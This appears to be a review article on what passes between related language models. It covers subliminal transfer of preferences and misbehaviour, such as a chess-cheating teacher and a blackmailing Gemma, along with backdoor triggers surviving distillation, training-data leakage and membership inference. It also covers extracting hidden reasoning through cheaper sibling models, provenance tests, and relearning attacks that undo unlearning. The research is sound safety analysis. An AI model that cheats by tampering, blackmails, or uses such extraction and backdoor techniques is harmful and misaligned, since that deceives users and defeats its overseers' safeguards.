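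The sentiment passed from Google's Gemma 3 to another company's model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. After training on Gemma 3's answers, GPT-4.1 named the UK as its favourite in answer to about half of the test questions, whereas models trained on neutral answers almost never named the favoured subject. Further filtering by a judge told exactly what to look for did not help, and the rate was still 44% when another model paraphrased every answer. Results varied a lot between models and between training runs of the same model. Qwen3 14B named Ronald Reagan in 96% of its answers after one run, but Catholicism in only 12% after another.

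The likely explanation is that the answers still contained traces of meaning, too faint to see in any one answer but evidently detectable across thousands. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) represented the meaning of each answer as numbers, averaged these across a data set, and subtracted the average for neutral answers to the same questions. For GPT-4.1's pro-UK answers, the words closest to the difference included "telly", "bloke" and "Brits". When they had neutral answers from the same teacher, their best method found a word related to the hidden subject in 97% of cases, with a false alarm rate of 7%. When they didn't know the teacher, these rates were 57% and 11%.

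Traits that nobody planted can also pass between model families this way. Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, trained Nvidia's Nemotron on answers from Gemma 4, which blackmails almost every time in a well-known test scenario. In the version with conflicting goals, Nemotron's blackmail rate rose from about 5% to 26%. Deleting all the role-play prompts from the data made no difference, but replacing Gemma's answers to those prompts with answers from a model that rarely blackmails lowered the rate to 8.7%, apparently because Nemotron learned from the new answers.

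Shared lineage thus matters most when the data carry no meaning that another model could use. Feng and colleagues found some transfer between different base models even when the data were only numbers, but it was weak. For sentiments in ordinary text, transfer between unrelated models is already high, so a provider gains much less by keeping teacher and student unrelated.

### Can a skill pass this way?

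A favourite animal is a simple trait that a one-line prompt can produce. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether subliminal learning could pass on something harder. The teacher and student came from the same starting model.

The most demanding task was to predict the outputs of a small random network, which no model could have seen in pretraining. The teacher learned to account for 92% of the variation in the outputs. The student trained on the teacher's word lists and answers to everyday instructions, from which the researchers had removed digits and task-related words. It accounted for 38% of the variation, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula. But this worked only with logit distillation, in which the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to possible next tokens. When the student trained on the teacher's written text alone,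 it learned to answer in the right format but accounted for none of the variation.

Training on text alone improved a skill that the student already had. Training on 11,000 unrelated answers from a teacher good at counting letters raised a student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% in a variant of the experiment. A control student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6%. The best steering vector the researchers found reached 48.8%, less than the 59.8% from training, so a single vector probably doesn't capture everything the student picked up from the teacher.

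A tendency to misbehave can also pass between models. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher model to cheat at computer chess by tampering with the game, then trained student models on lists of numbers it generated. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model without this training.

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) report in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* that benchmark knowledge also passes through numbers. They trained teacher models on questions from two science benchmarks, then trained student models on number lists from those teachers. On GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions, the students' average score rose by 3.17 percentage points.

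Part of that gain did not come from the teacher's training on GPQA. After training on numbers generated by a teacher, the smallest student's score rose by 3.54 points if the teacher had been trained on GPQA and by 2.02 points if it had not. The difference is three of the test's 198 questions, which could easily be chance. The result is much stronger on ARC-Challenge, a school-level science test, where the same student scored 56.3% with the benchmark-trained teacher and 47.4% with the other. The two Gemma students gained almost nothing on that test.

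That small student is also a different size from its teacher, so the two can't have started from the same weights and the theorem doesn't apply. Some of the gain may come from learning the format of multiple-choice answers rather than science, since format passed most easily in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment. On this evidence, training on numbers can improve a student's benchmark score, but it is unclear how much of the improvement reflects knowledge.

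### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary backdoors mostly don't survive distillation on clean data, with the triggers they tested working on the students less than 6% of the time. These triggers are usually rare strings that hardly occur in the training data, so the student has little to learn them from. Backdoors that the researchers designed to survive distillation worked up to about 60% of the time.

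Mansurov and colleagues tested a backdoor of this second kind, which made the teachers refuse 99% to 100% of requests containing the trigger. The table gives the students' refusal rates on such requests:

| Student | Written numbers | Probabilities for numbers | Written everyday answers | Probabilities for everyday answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, same size as its teacher | 0.5% | 9.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
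| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.0% | 6.5% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma 4B, same size as its teacher | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |

Almost nothing passed through written text, whether numbers or everyday answers. The teacher's probabilities carry more information because they also cover alternatives it didn't write. For example, a backdoored teacher may answer a request normally while giving a refusal slightly more probability than it would without the backdoor, and written answers rarely show this difference.

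Dubiński and colleagues did pass a backdoor through numbers, but their student, too, learned from probabilities. The teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a female name, and the student did so for 23.5% of prompts with female names and none with male names. The researchers also report a success with written numbers alone, using a steered teacher and 4.5 million number lists. The two studies therefore agree fairly well that backdoors can pass through numbers, but that written numbers are a poor way to pass them.

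If the distillation data contain the trigger, the student may learn the backdoor from the data rather than from the teacher. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues separated these possibilities in *Inherited or Learned?* (November 2026). They distilled backdoored teachers into smaller students of the same family, using 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger. They also trained students without a teacher on the same prompts, with human-written answers to the clean prompts and the fixed refusal as the answer to the other 150.

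They measure selectivity, the rate at which a model gives the refusal after the real trigger minus its rate after six similar strings. A model that refuses after any strange ending scores close to 0, and one that refuses only after the trigger scores close to 1.

| Student family | Position of trigger | With teacher | Without teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | End of prompt | 0.910 | 0.886 |
| Gemma | End of prompt | 0.805 | 0.771 |
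| Qwen | End of prompt | 0.513 | 0.013 |
| Llama | Random | 0.190 | 0.030 |
| Gemma | Random | 0.537 | 0.098 |
| Qwen | Random | −0.026 | −0.012 |

With the trigger at the end, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well without a teacher, so anyone who measured only the distilled students would have wrongly attributed it to the teacher instead of the 150 triggered examples. The Qwen student did need its teacher. Most of the teacher's help came through the text it wrote, even though the refusals in the triggered examples were the same with and without a teacher. This may be because its own family's style is easier for a student to imitate than human writing, which leaves more capacity to learn the few triggered examples.

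### Distilling a restricted model into a public one

Conditions for subliminal learning are nearly ideal when a provider distils a restricted model into a cheaper public one built on the same base. The models share a starting point, data is plentiful, and the provider can use the restricted model's output probabilities, which outsiders rarely see in full. Removing every answer about hacking from the data would stop the public model from learning hacking from visible examples, but the remaining answers might still pass on some of the restricted model's traits.

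The restricted skill itself is probably not the main concern. In these experiments, student models learned only part of a skill, and the hardest skill transferred only through the teacher's output probabilities. A public coding model will learn more about hacking from ordinary code than from hidden patterns in unrelated answers.

A reduced tendency to refuse is a more plausible problem. Some restricted models, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, differ from their public relatives mainly in that they refuse less. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) traced refusal to one direction in a model's internal state, and Blank and colleagues' account predicts that broad tendencies of this kind will pass from teacher to student. If a provider used such a model as a teacher, the student might become easier to misuse even if every answer it learned from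 was harmless. None of these studies tested this on a commercial model, but the results with misaligned and chess-cheating teachers make it a reasonable worry.

Outsiders who distil a restricted model into an unrelated open-weight one would miss most of the traits that need shared weights to transfer. They would have a better chance of getting them if the provider let them train a close relative of the restricted model. This is realistic because OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which Cloud and colleagues used to obtain their GPT results, lets customers train OpenAI's models on their own data.

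A provider can reduce the risk by choosing a less restricted teacher or a student with a different base, or by training on written answers instead of probabilities. For sensitive subjects, Conmy's results suggest that the provider should replace the restricted model's answers with those of a better-behaved model instead of just deleting them. All of these measures reduce the benefit of distillation, since the restricted model is usually the best teacher available and its probabilities contain more information than its text.

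## What does a cheap or open relative reveal about a confidential one?

Providers also keep information from outsiders, such as what they trained a model on, whose private text was in the data, how the model reasons before it answers and, often, which other models it descends from. Someone who can't examine the confidential model may still be able to query, download or compare its relatives. Shared lineage matters more for some of these secrets than it does for jailbreaks, but others have leaked without the use of a relative.

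### Training data and vocabulary

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, but not their training data. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes the data only as mostly English text with a focus on science, programming and general knowledge. OpenAI does say that their tokenizer extends the one used by the closed models GPT-4o and o4-mini. GPT-5, also closed, uses the same basic vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens.

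A model's weights include an embedding for every token, a list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. Training adjusts an embedding mostly when its token appears in the text. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, so the embedding of a token that never appears gradually gets smaller. The length of an embedding (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) is therefore a clue to whether its token appeared in the training text.

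An independent researcher measured these lengths for gpt-oss in September 2025. About 936 tokens had embeddings with lengths of around 2, compared with more than 200 for the longest. Nearly all were either placeholders reserved for special purposes or single bytes that normal text rarely produces, so their absence from the training data is unsurprising.

The long embeddings belonged to common English words and, more strangely, to Chinese phrases from gambling and pornography websites. The researcher picked 50 Chinese tokens with long embeddings and asked GPT-5, its two smaller versions and both gpt-oss models to translate each one four times. Of the 49 tokens with published results, GPT-5 translated 18 correctly every time and 19 incorrectly every time. Claude 4, the control, always answered correctly, so the phrases themselves are not hard to translate.

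The gpt-oss evidence comes directly from the weights, but it depends on the assumption that weight decay acted on the embeddings in the usual way. The odd phrases in the vocabulary have their own tokens because they were common in the text OpenAI used to build the tokenizer, which may not be the text it used to train the models. The tokenizer was already public, so nobody needed the gpt-oss weights to find this out.

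The evidence about GPT-5 comes from the translation test. A model receives each token as a number rather than as characters, so it has no basis for translating a token that wasn't in its training data. The 18 phrases GPT-5 translated therefore very probably appeared there at least once. Its failures are weaker evidence that a phrase was absent, because some phrases may have appeared too rarely for it to learn them. The test also doesn't show where the phrases came from. Models tended to recognise phrases with more search hits on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but a phrase that is common there is probably common elsewhere too.

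The open relative helped mainly by narrowing the search. Any customer could have run the test on GPT-5, but trying all 200,000 tokens four times each would have taken 800,000 questions instead of 200. The leak was also minor, since it suggests that some spam got through OpenAI's filters but doesn't come close to revealing how OpenAI put together its training data.

Outsiders can learn facts about a model's design without using a relative. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used the probabilities that OpenAI's API returned to work out the width of several closed OpenAI models, which is how many numbers the internal state has for each token. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make this harder.

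### Private text in the training data

Models can memorise passages from their training data and repeat them word for word. If a company trains a large model on confidential documents and sells a small model distilled from it, customers of the small one might be able to recover some of that text. Yet distillation has a reputation for protecting privacy, because the student is supposed to learn general patterns and not the details.

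Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, tested this with a million passages of web text. They trained a large teacher model on the passages, then trained a small student on the same passages with the teacher's probabilities as a guide. For comparison, they trained a second small model without a teacher. They counted a passage as memorised if a model given its first 50 tokens reproduced the next 50 exactly.

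| Model family | Student | Small model without a teacher | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.07% | 0.17% | 0.33% |
| OLMo 2 | 0.09% | 0.40% | 8.90% |
| Qwen3 | 0.26% | 0.86% | 3.45% |

In every family, the student memorised less than the small model trained without a teacher. The Pythia student still memorised 706 passages, but the teacher and the other small model had both memorised 676 of these. Most were repetitive or predictable text that a model of this size would probably have memorised anyway.

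To isolate what came from the teacher, the researchers looked at the 1,955 passages that the Pythia teacher had memorised and the small model trained without a teacher had not. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities memorised only 18 of them, while one trained on the teacher's written text memorised 50. Hidden triggers, by contrast, passed far better through probabilities than through text. Someone who distils a closed model from outside usually has to work with written text, which was the riskier method in this experiment.

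Even 50 is probably high for an ordinary distillation, because the researchers produced the written text by giving the teacher the opening of each of the million passages and letting it continue. Whatever the teacher had memorised therefore went into the student's training data. A provider that collected answers to everyday questions would pass on much less, unless the questions happened to prompt the teacher to repeat private text.

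Exact matching also misses near-copies. Borkar and colleagues found the same advantage for distillation when they allowed approximate matches. But *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that open models readily repeat data from their post-training, and that approximate string matching would have undercounted it by a factor of at least ten. A base model trained on the recovered data reached a meaningful part of the original model's performance. The paper therefore describes distillation as indirect training on the teacher's data set.

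An open model can reveal part of a closed model's training recipe if the two share post-training data. OpenAI used a similar post-training process for gpt-oss and the closed o4-mini, but it has not disclosed whether their data overlapped. If the data did overlap, part of what people can recover from gpt-oss would also be part of o4-mini's recipe.

An attacker may only want to know whether a document was in the training data, which can be sensitive if the document is, say, a patient's record. Finding this out is called membership inference. *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that attackers can use students to infer which private data their teacher learned from, and that the extent of the leak depends on the distillation method. *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared 12 teacher-student pairs and found that it was harder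 to infer which texts had been in the training data from the teachers than from the students. A student can therefore repeat fewer passages than its teacher and still be more vulnerable to membership inference.

A model's family seems to determine which training passages it leaks. When Borkar and colleagues trained small Pythia, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models on the same data, the three families memorised entirely different passages. Within the Pythia family, the large teacher had memorised about 80% of the passages memorised by the small model trained without a teacher. An unrelated model trained on the same confidential documents would also leak passages from them, but different ones.

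Providers can fairly easily reduce how much a student memorises by filtering the training data before distillation. The researchers could predict in advance which passages the student would memorise from how well the text compresses and how confidently the teacher predicts it. When they removed the 706 memorised passages and distilled again, the new student memorised only four.

### Comparing two versions of a model

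Two versions of a model can reveal more together than either does alone. If a company adapts an open-weight model and publishes the result, anyone can compare it with the original to look for what changed.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes such comparisons for 33 models, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject such as risky financial advice or false facts about baking. The researchers gave the original and fine-tuned versions the same web text, unrelated to the fine-tuning, and recorded how their internal states differed on the first few tokens. The differences still pointed to the subject of the fine-tuning. An AI agent that could see them was more than twice as good at identifying the broad subject as agents that could only chat with the models, and more than 30 times as good at identifying specific details.

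One of the 33 was a Qwen model that had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. The comparison produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the agent correctly concluded that the training had made the model favour cats. A provider could use the same kind of comparison to check a student model for subliminal traits before releasing it.

Such traces also appear in vision-language models. *The Illusion of Expertise* (2026) reports that differences in internal state identified the models' fine-tuning subject in 12 of 12 cases. Guessing among the three possible subjects would have got about four right. The overall pattern of the differences revealed the subject, but the individual words they promoted did not, which suggests that checking only for telltale words can miss a trace.

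These results apply mainly to narrow training. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, but sometimes made the model learn the intended subject less well. A commercial assistant learns from a broad mixture, so comparing it with its base model would probably reveal much less. The method also needs the internal states of both versions, so outsiders can't use it on models they can reach only through an API.

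Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their data removed. The most thorough way to remove it from a model is exact unlearning, which means retraining the model without it. But if the old version is still available, the differences between the two versions indicate what was removed, much as comparing two editions of a telephone directory shows which names were taken out.

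Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, measured how much deleted text an attacker could recover this way. They fine-tuned two models on three standard test sets, then repeated the fine-tuning without a tenth of the data. The attacker knew the first half of each deleted text and had to reproduce the rest exactly:

| Test set | Model | New version alone | Old version alone | Both versions |
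|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE | Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU | Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| WMDP | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| WMDP | Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The new version reveals almost nothing by itself, so the deletion worked in that narrow sense. Using both versions recovered 2.5 to 12.3 percentage points more than using the old one alone. For Llama 2 on MUSE, the old version alone accounted for most of the recovery.

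The attack depends entirely on the two models being closely related, since it uses versions that differ only in the deleted data. It also assumes that the attacker knows half of every text and has the weights or the output probabilities of both models. Commercial providers usually change much else between versions, which would make the deleted text harder to pick out. The risk is greatest for open-weight models, because people keep old copies, whereas the provider of a closed model can withdraw the old version when it releases the new one.

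### Hidden reasoning

Customers of commercial reasoning models mostly see a summary of the reasoning or none of it. Anthropic tells developers that they never receive the raw reasoning as readable text, only as an encrypted copy for their software to send back in later turns.

Companies hide their models' reasoning partly to prevent distillation, since students that learn from a teacher's reasoning do substantially better than students that learn only from its answers. OpenAI gives other reasons in its advice on gpt-oss, whose reasoning is open to anyone. It warns developers not to show the reasoning directly to users because it may contain false or harmful statements, or information that the developer told the model to leave out. In OpenAI's example, a model told never to mention the number 5 mostly avoids it in its answers but uses it freely in its reasoning.

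OpenAI also avoids training its models' reasoning to look good, so that it stays useful for detecting misbehaviour. A company that showed raw reasoning to customers would have an incentive to make it look better, which would make it less useful for monitoring. This is a better argument for confidentiality than protecting trade secrets, because the public benefits too.

Anthropic has good reason to block attempts to extract reasoning outright instead of passing them to a fallback model. Using a less capable model reduces the danger when the risk comes from the answering model's capability, but a secret is equally valuable whichever model reveals it.

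The block also affects developers who mean no harm. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the usual trigger is a prompt that asks the model to write out its thinking, for example in a scratchpad before the answer or in a field labelled "reasoning". Many developers wrote such prompts to get better answers, and Anthropic tells them to change the prompt rather than try another model. Customers can still ask Claude to explain an answer. The same documentation lists Haiku 5.5 among the models with safety classifiers, so the newest model in Anthropic's cheapest line now has them too.

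*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) found that, for a time, cheap, less protected models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could be used to reveal the hidden reasoning of stronger models from the same company, except Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest public model. The same work recovered passwords and API keys from public records of AI agents.

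The cheap models mattered because they belonged to the same service and had weaker safeguards. The leak came from how each provider's system handled reasoning and didn't require the models to share weights or training data, so a test that measured only how similar two models are would have missed it. Panfilov and colleagues report that all three providers acknowledged the problem and that the attacks no longer work.

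Anthropic has since restricted moving reasoning from advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards, according to its *Preserved thinking*. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can use each other's reasoning and that of cheaper models, but no other model can use theirs. Designers of military computer systems have long applied the same principle, letting information move up to a more trusted level but not down.

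The restriction has drawbacks. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*, when a conversation moves to a model that can't use the earlier reasoning, the new model has to answer without it. This also happens after every refusal, because none of the permitted fallback models can use the reasoning of the model that refused. Developers who edit earlier parts of a conversation, often to shorten it, may get an error.

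Encrypting reasoning can also harm the customers it is supposed to serve. People who published records of their agents' work could not see the hidden reasoning, so they could not remove private details from it. Some of those details did not appear in what the user had typed. Panfilov and colleagues leave open whether providers should encrypt reasoning at all.

### Rebuilding reasoning from answers

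Even perfect encryption of a model's reasoning leaves its answers and summaries visible. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a helper model to write plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and, if available, a summary. They first tried this on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, where they could check the result against its real reasoning.

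With summaries, the reconstructed reasoning was on average about 81% as long as the original and scored 52.8 out of 100 for overlap in wording. Without summaries it scored 49.0, so withholding them would have protected little. Any two attempts at the same problem share many words, and a model with no special training scored 35.4 with summaries and 37.6 without. The helper had learned from a small student of DeepSeek-R1, so it shared a training lineage with its target.

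To reconstruct the hidden reasoning of the closed model GPT-5.4 mini, the researchers used helpers trained on reasoning from DeepSeek's models, which have no known relation to it. They could not check the reconstructions against the originals, so they measured how well other models learned from the reconstructions. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 31.6% on JEEBench, a test of science and mathematics problems, after training on the reconstructions, compared with 19.7% after training on reasoning by the small DeepSeek model behind the helper. The 12-point difference must have come largely from GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries.

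Another result looks more dramatic but is harder to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B scored 52.4% on a mathematics test after training on reconstructed reasoning, compared with 16.4% after training on GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers. Some of this gap may exist because training on the summaries and answers made the model worse. In a similar test, Qwen's score fell from 71.2% to 61.0% after training on answers alone.

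A relative may still make reconstruction more accurate. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) points out that a helper trained on one model's reasoning may do poorly on a target that reasons differently, and proposes learning from several models. A model from the target's family might be a particularly good source, but Zhang and colleagues' results show that an outsider can do the reconstruction without one.

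Reconstructing hidden reasoning recovers much of what makes it useful for training, but it can't recover a password that appeared only in the hidden text. Encryption therefore protects customers' private details better than it protects the provider's lead over its competitors.

### Establishing that two models are related

A model's ancestry can also be secret. Providers seldom promise to keep it confidential, but they often don't disclose it, as with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. An attacker who knew a model's ancestry could choose the best related model to practice on, and a developer might want to know whether a competitor has built on its model without permission.

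An outsider with access to two models' weights can test whether the models could have come from separate training runs. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes ways to do this without either developer's cooperation. But these methods can't determine whether one model descends from the other or both descend from a common ancestor, which someone alleging unauthorised copying would need to know.

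Outsiders can usually see only a closed model's outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes giving the suspected child and parent many varied prompts and counting how often their outputs match. Unrelated models also match sometimes, so the test includes a group of them as controls. Suppose the suspected child matches the suspected parent on 40% of prompts and the closest control on 25%. With 1,000 independent prompts for each comparison, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so a 15-point gap would be strong evidence. With 100 prompts, the standard error would be about 6.5 points, and the same gap would be much weaker evidence.

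The result depends on what the comparison controls for. Two models from different companies may agree unusually often because both learned from the same public data or from the same third model. A model's exact wording can also change when its provider adds a system prompt or trains it further. *Stemma* (2026) tries to avoid the wording problem by sorting answers into a fixed set of decisions and comparing the decisions. It reports more consistent results than earlier methods.

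A developer can run a stronger test on suspected copies of its own model than outsiders can, because it knows the order in which the model saw its training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses this order to calculate how likely the evidence would be if the other model, or a piece of text, were independent of the developer's model. An outside auditor could check the result even if the developer revealed the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. However, the tests need either a lot of text from the suspected model or the retraining of several models.

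Some evidence of ancestry comes from research on other questions. The jailbreak profiles in Chang and colleagues' twin study worked as fingerprints, and Cloud and colleagues suspected that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had a common origin because a preference passed between them when one was trained on numbers the other had generated.

A skill learned from unpublished data can also reveal that a model was copied. In 2024, a team that included Stanford students released Llama 3-V, an open model for text and images, as its own work. The developers of a Chinese model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, noticed that Llama 3-V could read ancient characters on bamboo slips and made the same mistakes as their model. They had prepared the training data for that skill themselves and had not published it. Two members of the Llama 3-V team apologised and withdrew the model.

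The evidence about Kimi K3 is much weaker. When Panfilov and colleagues gave K3 the opening of Opus 4.8's reasoning, the rest of K3's reasoning and its answer shifted towards Claude's style. They saw no comparable effect in other models, such as Inkling. This suggests that K3 learned from Claude's outputs, but those outputs could have come from public web pages, and a model that is good at continuing text in any style might react the same way.

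## How can a provider show that a cheaper relative is safe to release?

Many cheap AI models are trained on the outputs of more expensive ones from the same company. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes distilling models of Flash size and below from larger ones, using a shortened list of the larger model's probabilities for each token. In 2024, Meta made its two smallest Llama 3.2 models by cutting parts out of Llama 3.1 8B and training the remainder on the output probabilities of larger Llama models.

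Distillation is meant to preserve the teacher's skills, which may include some the provider has promised to withhold. Before releasing the student, the provider can try to remove those skills, or test how dangerous the student becomes when someone retrains it for harm. The provider can also argue that the student is no riskier than a relative it has already assessed.

### Filtering the training data

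The most direct way to keep a skill out of a model is to never teach it. OpenAI removed harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the pretraining data for its open-weight gpt-oss models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it reused filters made for GPT-4o, a closed model. OpenAI could therefore reuse safety work from a related model, but anything the GPT-4o filters miss would get into the newer models' data too.

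OpenAI does not report results for a version of gpt-oss trained without the filters, so their effect is hard to judge. The filters covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. A similar filter for hacking would also have to remove a lot of ordinary programming text. A model that can browse the web may look up what its developer left out of its training data.

Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so a provider that discovers a dangerous skill afterwards would have to start again. The cheaper alternative is unlearning, which trains a finished model further to make it lose a particular skill.

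### Unlearning hides more than it removes

Most unlearning is easy to undo. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which Łucki and colleagues concluded that existing methods are about as robust as ordinary safety training, because both mainly hide knowledge. Researchers test for hidden knowledge with a relearning attack, in which they briefly train the model on examples of the missing skill and measure how fast the skill returns.

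Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that the problem remains even when unlearning looks perfect judging by the model's outputs. They trained a small model on English and Korean text, with Korean standing in for the dangerous skill. They also trained an oracle, a model of the same design, on only the English text. Then they trained two students to match the oracle's outputs on both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

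Both students ended up behaving almost exactly like the oracle. But when the researchers trained them on Korean, the student that had started from the bilingual model learned it much faster than the one that had started from random weights, which was about as slow as the oracle. The researchers got the same result with arithmetic, where they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

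This is probably because training on outputs changes a model only as much as is needed to match them. A model that knows Korean can learn to stop producing it while the weights that encode it stay largely intact. A student that starts from random weights knows no Korean, and it never learns any because its teacher doesn't produce any. Starting from random weights should also block most subliminal learning, which works best when student and teacher begin from the same weights.

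### Unlearning before distillation

In practice, a provider has no oracle, since making one would require the perfect filtering the provider is trying to avoid. Lee and colleagues therefore used ordinary unlearning to suppress the skill in the original model, then distilled that model into a randomly initialized student. The student resisted relearning the skill far better than its teacher did, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data.

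This needs very little labelling. The researchers marked less than 0.01% of the pretraining data as examples of what to keep or remove. The distillation data still contained Korean documents, but the student trained on the suppressed teacher's predictions about them, which were useless for learning Korean.

The result depends on how well the first step works. In the arithmetic experiment, the best teacher kept 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction while scoring 1.3% on multiplication and division. A teacher trained with another unlearning method scored 62% and 6.8% respectively, and its student was less robust.

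Training from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the teacher's weights and then repairing them by distillation. They call this method UNDO. The student starts from

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

where α sets how much of the old model to discard and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0 the student is an exact copy of the teacher, and with α and β both at 1 it starts completely fresh. For example, if α is 0.6, β is 0.1, a weight is 0.5 and the noise is 0.3, the student begins with 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.218. Higher values of α made the skill harder to recover but required more training to repair the model. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60% to 80% of the compute.

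For a company that already plans to distil a cheap model, unlearning first adds little cost. But the students in this experiment were robust because they were trained from scratch, whereas Meta's small Llama 3.2 models began as parts of a larger one. If Meta had first unlearned something in the larger model, some of it might have survived in the small ones.

### Does it work on dangerous knowledge?

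Korean and English are much easier to separate than safe and dangerous science, so Lee and colleagues also tested UNDO on Gemma 2 2B using WMDP. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. UNDO made the model more resistant to relearning in biology and cybersecurity across seven kinds of attack. It also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by an average of 4.88%. Other methods offered a similar trade-off.

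The researchers suspect that they trained too little, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as Google used for pretraining. A large company could afford to distill on far more. Their explanation is plausible, but nobody has published the experiment at that larger scale, and a two-billion-parameter model has much less dangerous knowledge to remove than a frontier model.

Later studies confirm that ordinary unlearning is easily undone. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that a standard unlearning method lowered the open-weight model Zephyr 7B's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to 26%, about what guessing would give. Three passes of relearning brought it back to 51%. In a test with 60 relearning examples, accuracy reached 63%, compared with 36% for a version with the paper's added protection. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026)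 reports similar improvements from another method, which targets less prominent parts of the model's internal representations.

Both methods were stronger than what they replaced, but published defences have usually been tested only against attacks their inventors thought of. The tests also vary in difficulty. *DUET* (2026) distils a teacher that has been told to refuse certain questions into a student that refuses without being told. The student kept refusing questions about Harry Potter even when prompted to ignore earlier instructions. That resistance is useful for a model behind an API, but anyone with the weights can retrain the student, and retraining is a much harder test.

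An attacker may be able to restore a skill even after it has been perfectly removed from a model. The oracle in Lee and colleagues' experiment eventually learned Korean because the attackers had Korean text to train it on. Removing a skill from a cheaper model forces an attacker to retrain it, and how hard that is depends on the training material available. Kaunismaa and colleagues showed that a stronger model's harmless answers can supply some of that material.

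### Testing the worst case

A provider that can't show it has removed a skill can instead try to measure the most harm the model could do. This matters most for open-weight models, which the provider can't take back after release.

OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b before publishing it. It assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, a large computing budget and access to specialist data. Its researchers then played that attacker:

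1. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which removed most of its tendency to refuse.
2. For biology, they trained it to browse the web and gave it expert data relevant to biological threats.
3. For cybersecurity, they trained another version on hacking competitions, in which the player has to break into a system to find a hidden string.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded from the results that neither version reached High, the level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework at which a model needs strong safeguards.

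In the biology tests, every model tested, including OpenAI's closed o3, beat the average human expert score of 40% on a set of virology questions. But none matched the expert baselines on two harder tests of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. One of these used unpublished procedures and had a baseline of 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. The conclusion that gpt-oss-120b was below High therefore depends partly on judging that troubleshooting matters more than answering questions.

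In cybersecurity, the retrained model came within 3 percentage points of o3 on professional-level competition problems. No model completed an attack in simulated networks, even with hints, so that test doesn't show how far each model is from being able to.

OpenAI also asked outside experts to review its method. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the experts considered most urgent. One recommendation particularly relevant to related models was to measure what an attacker could do by combining models, with an open model completing the steps that a closed one refuses. OpenAI declined, saying that closed models rarely refused its harmless stand-in tasks, so the test would reveal little about real malicious ones. That is a fair criticism of those tasks, but it doesn't establish how much a weak, compliant model adds to a strong one that refuses only a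 few steps.

### Why a worst-case test goes out of date

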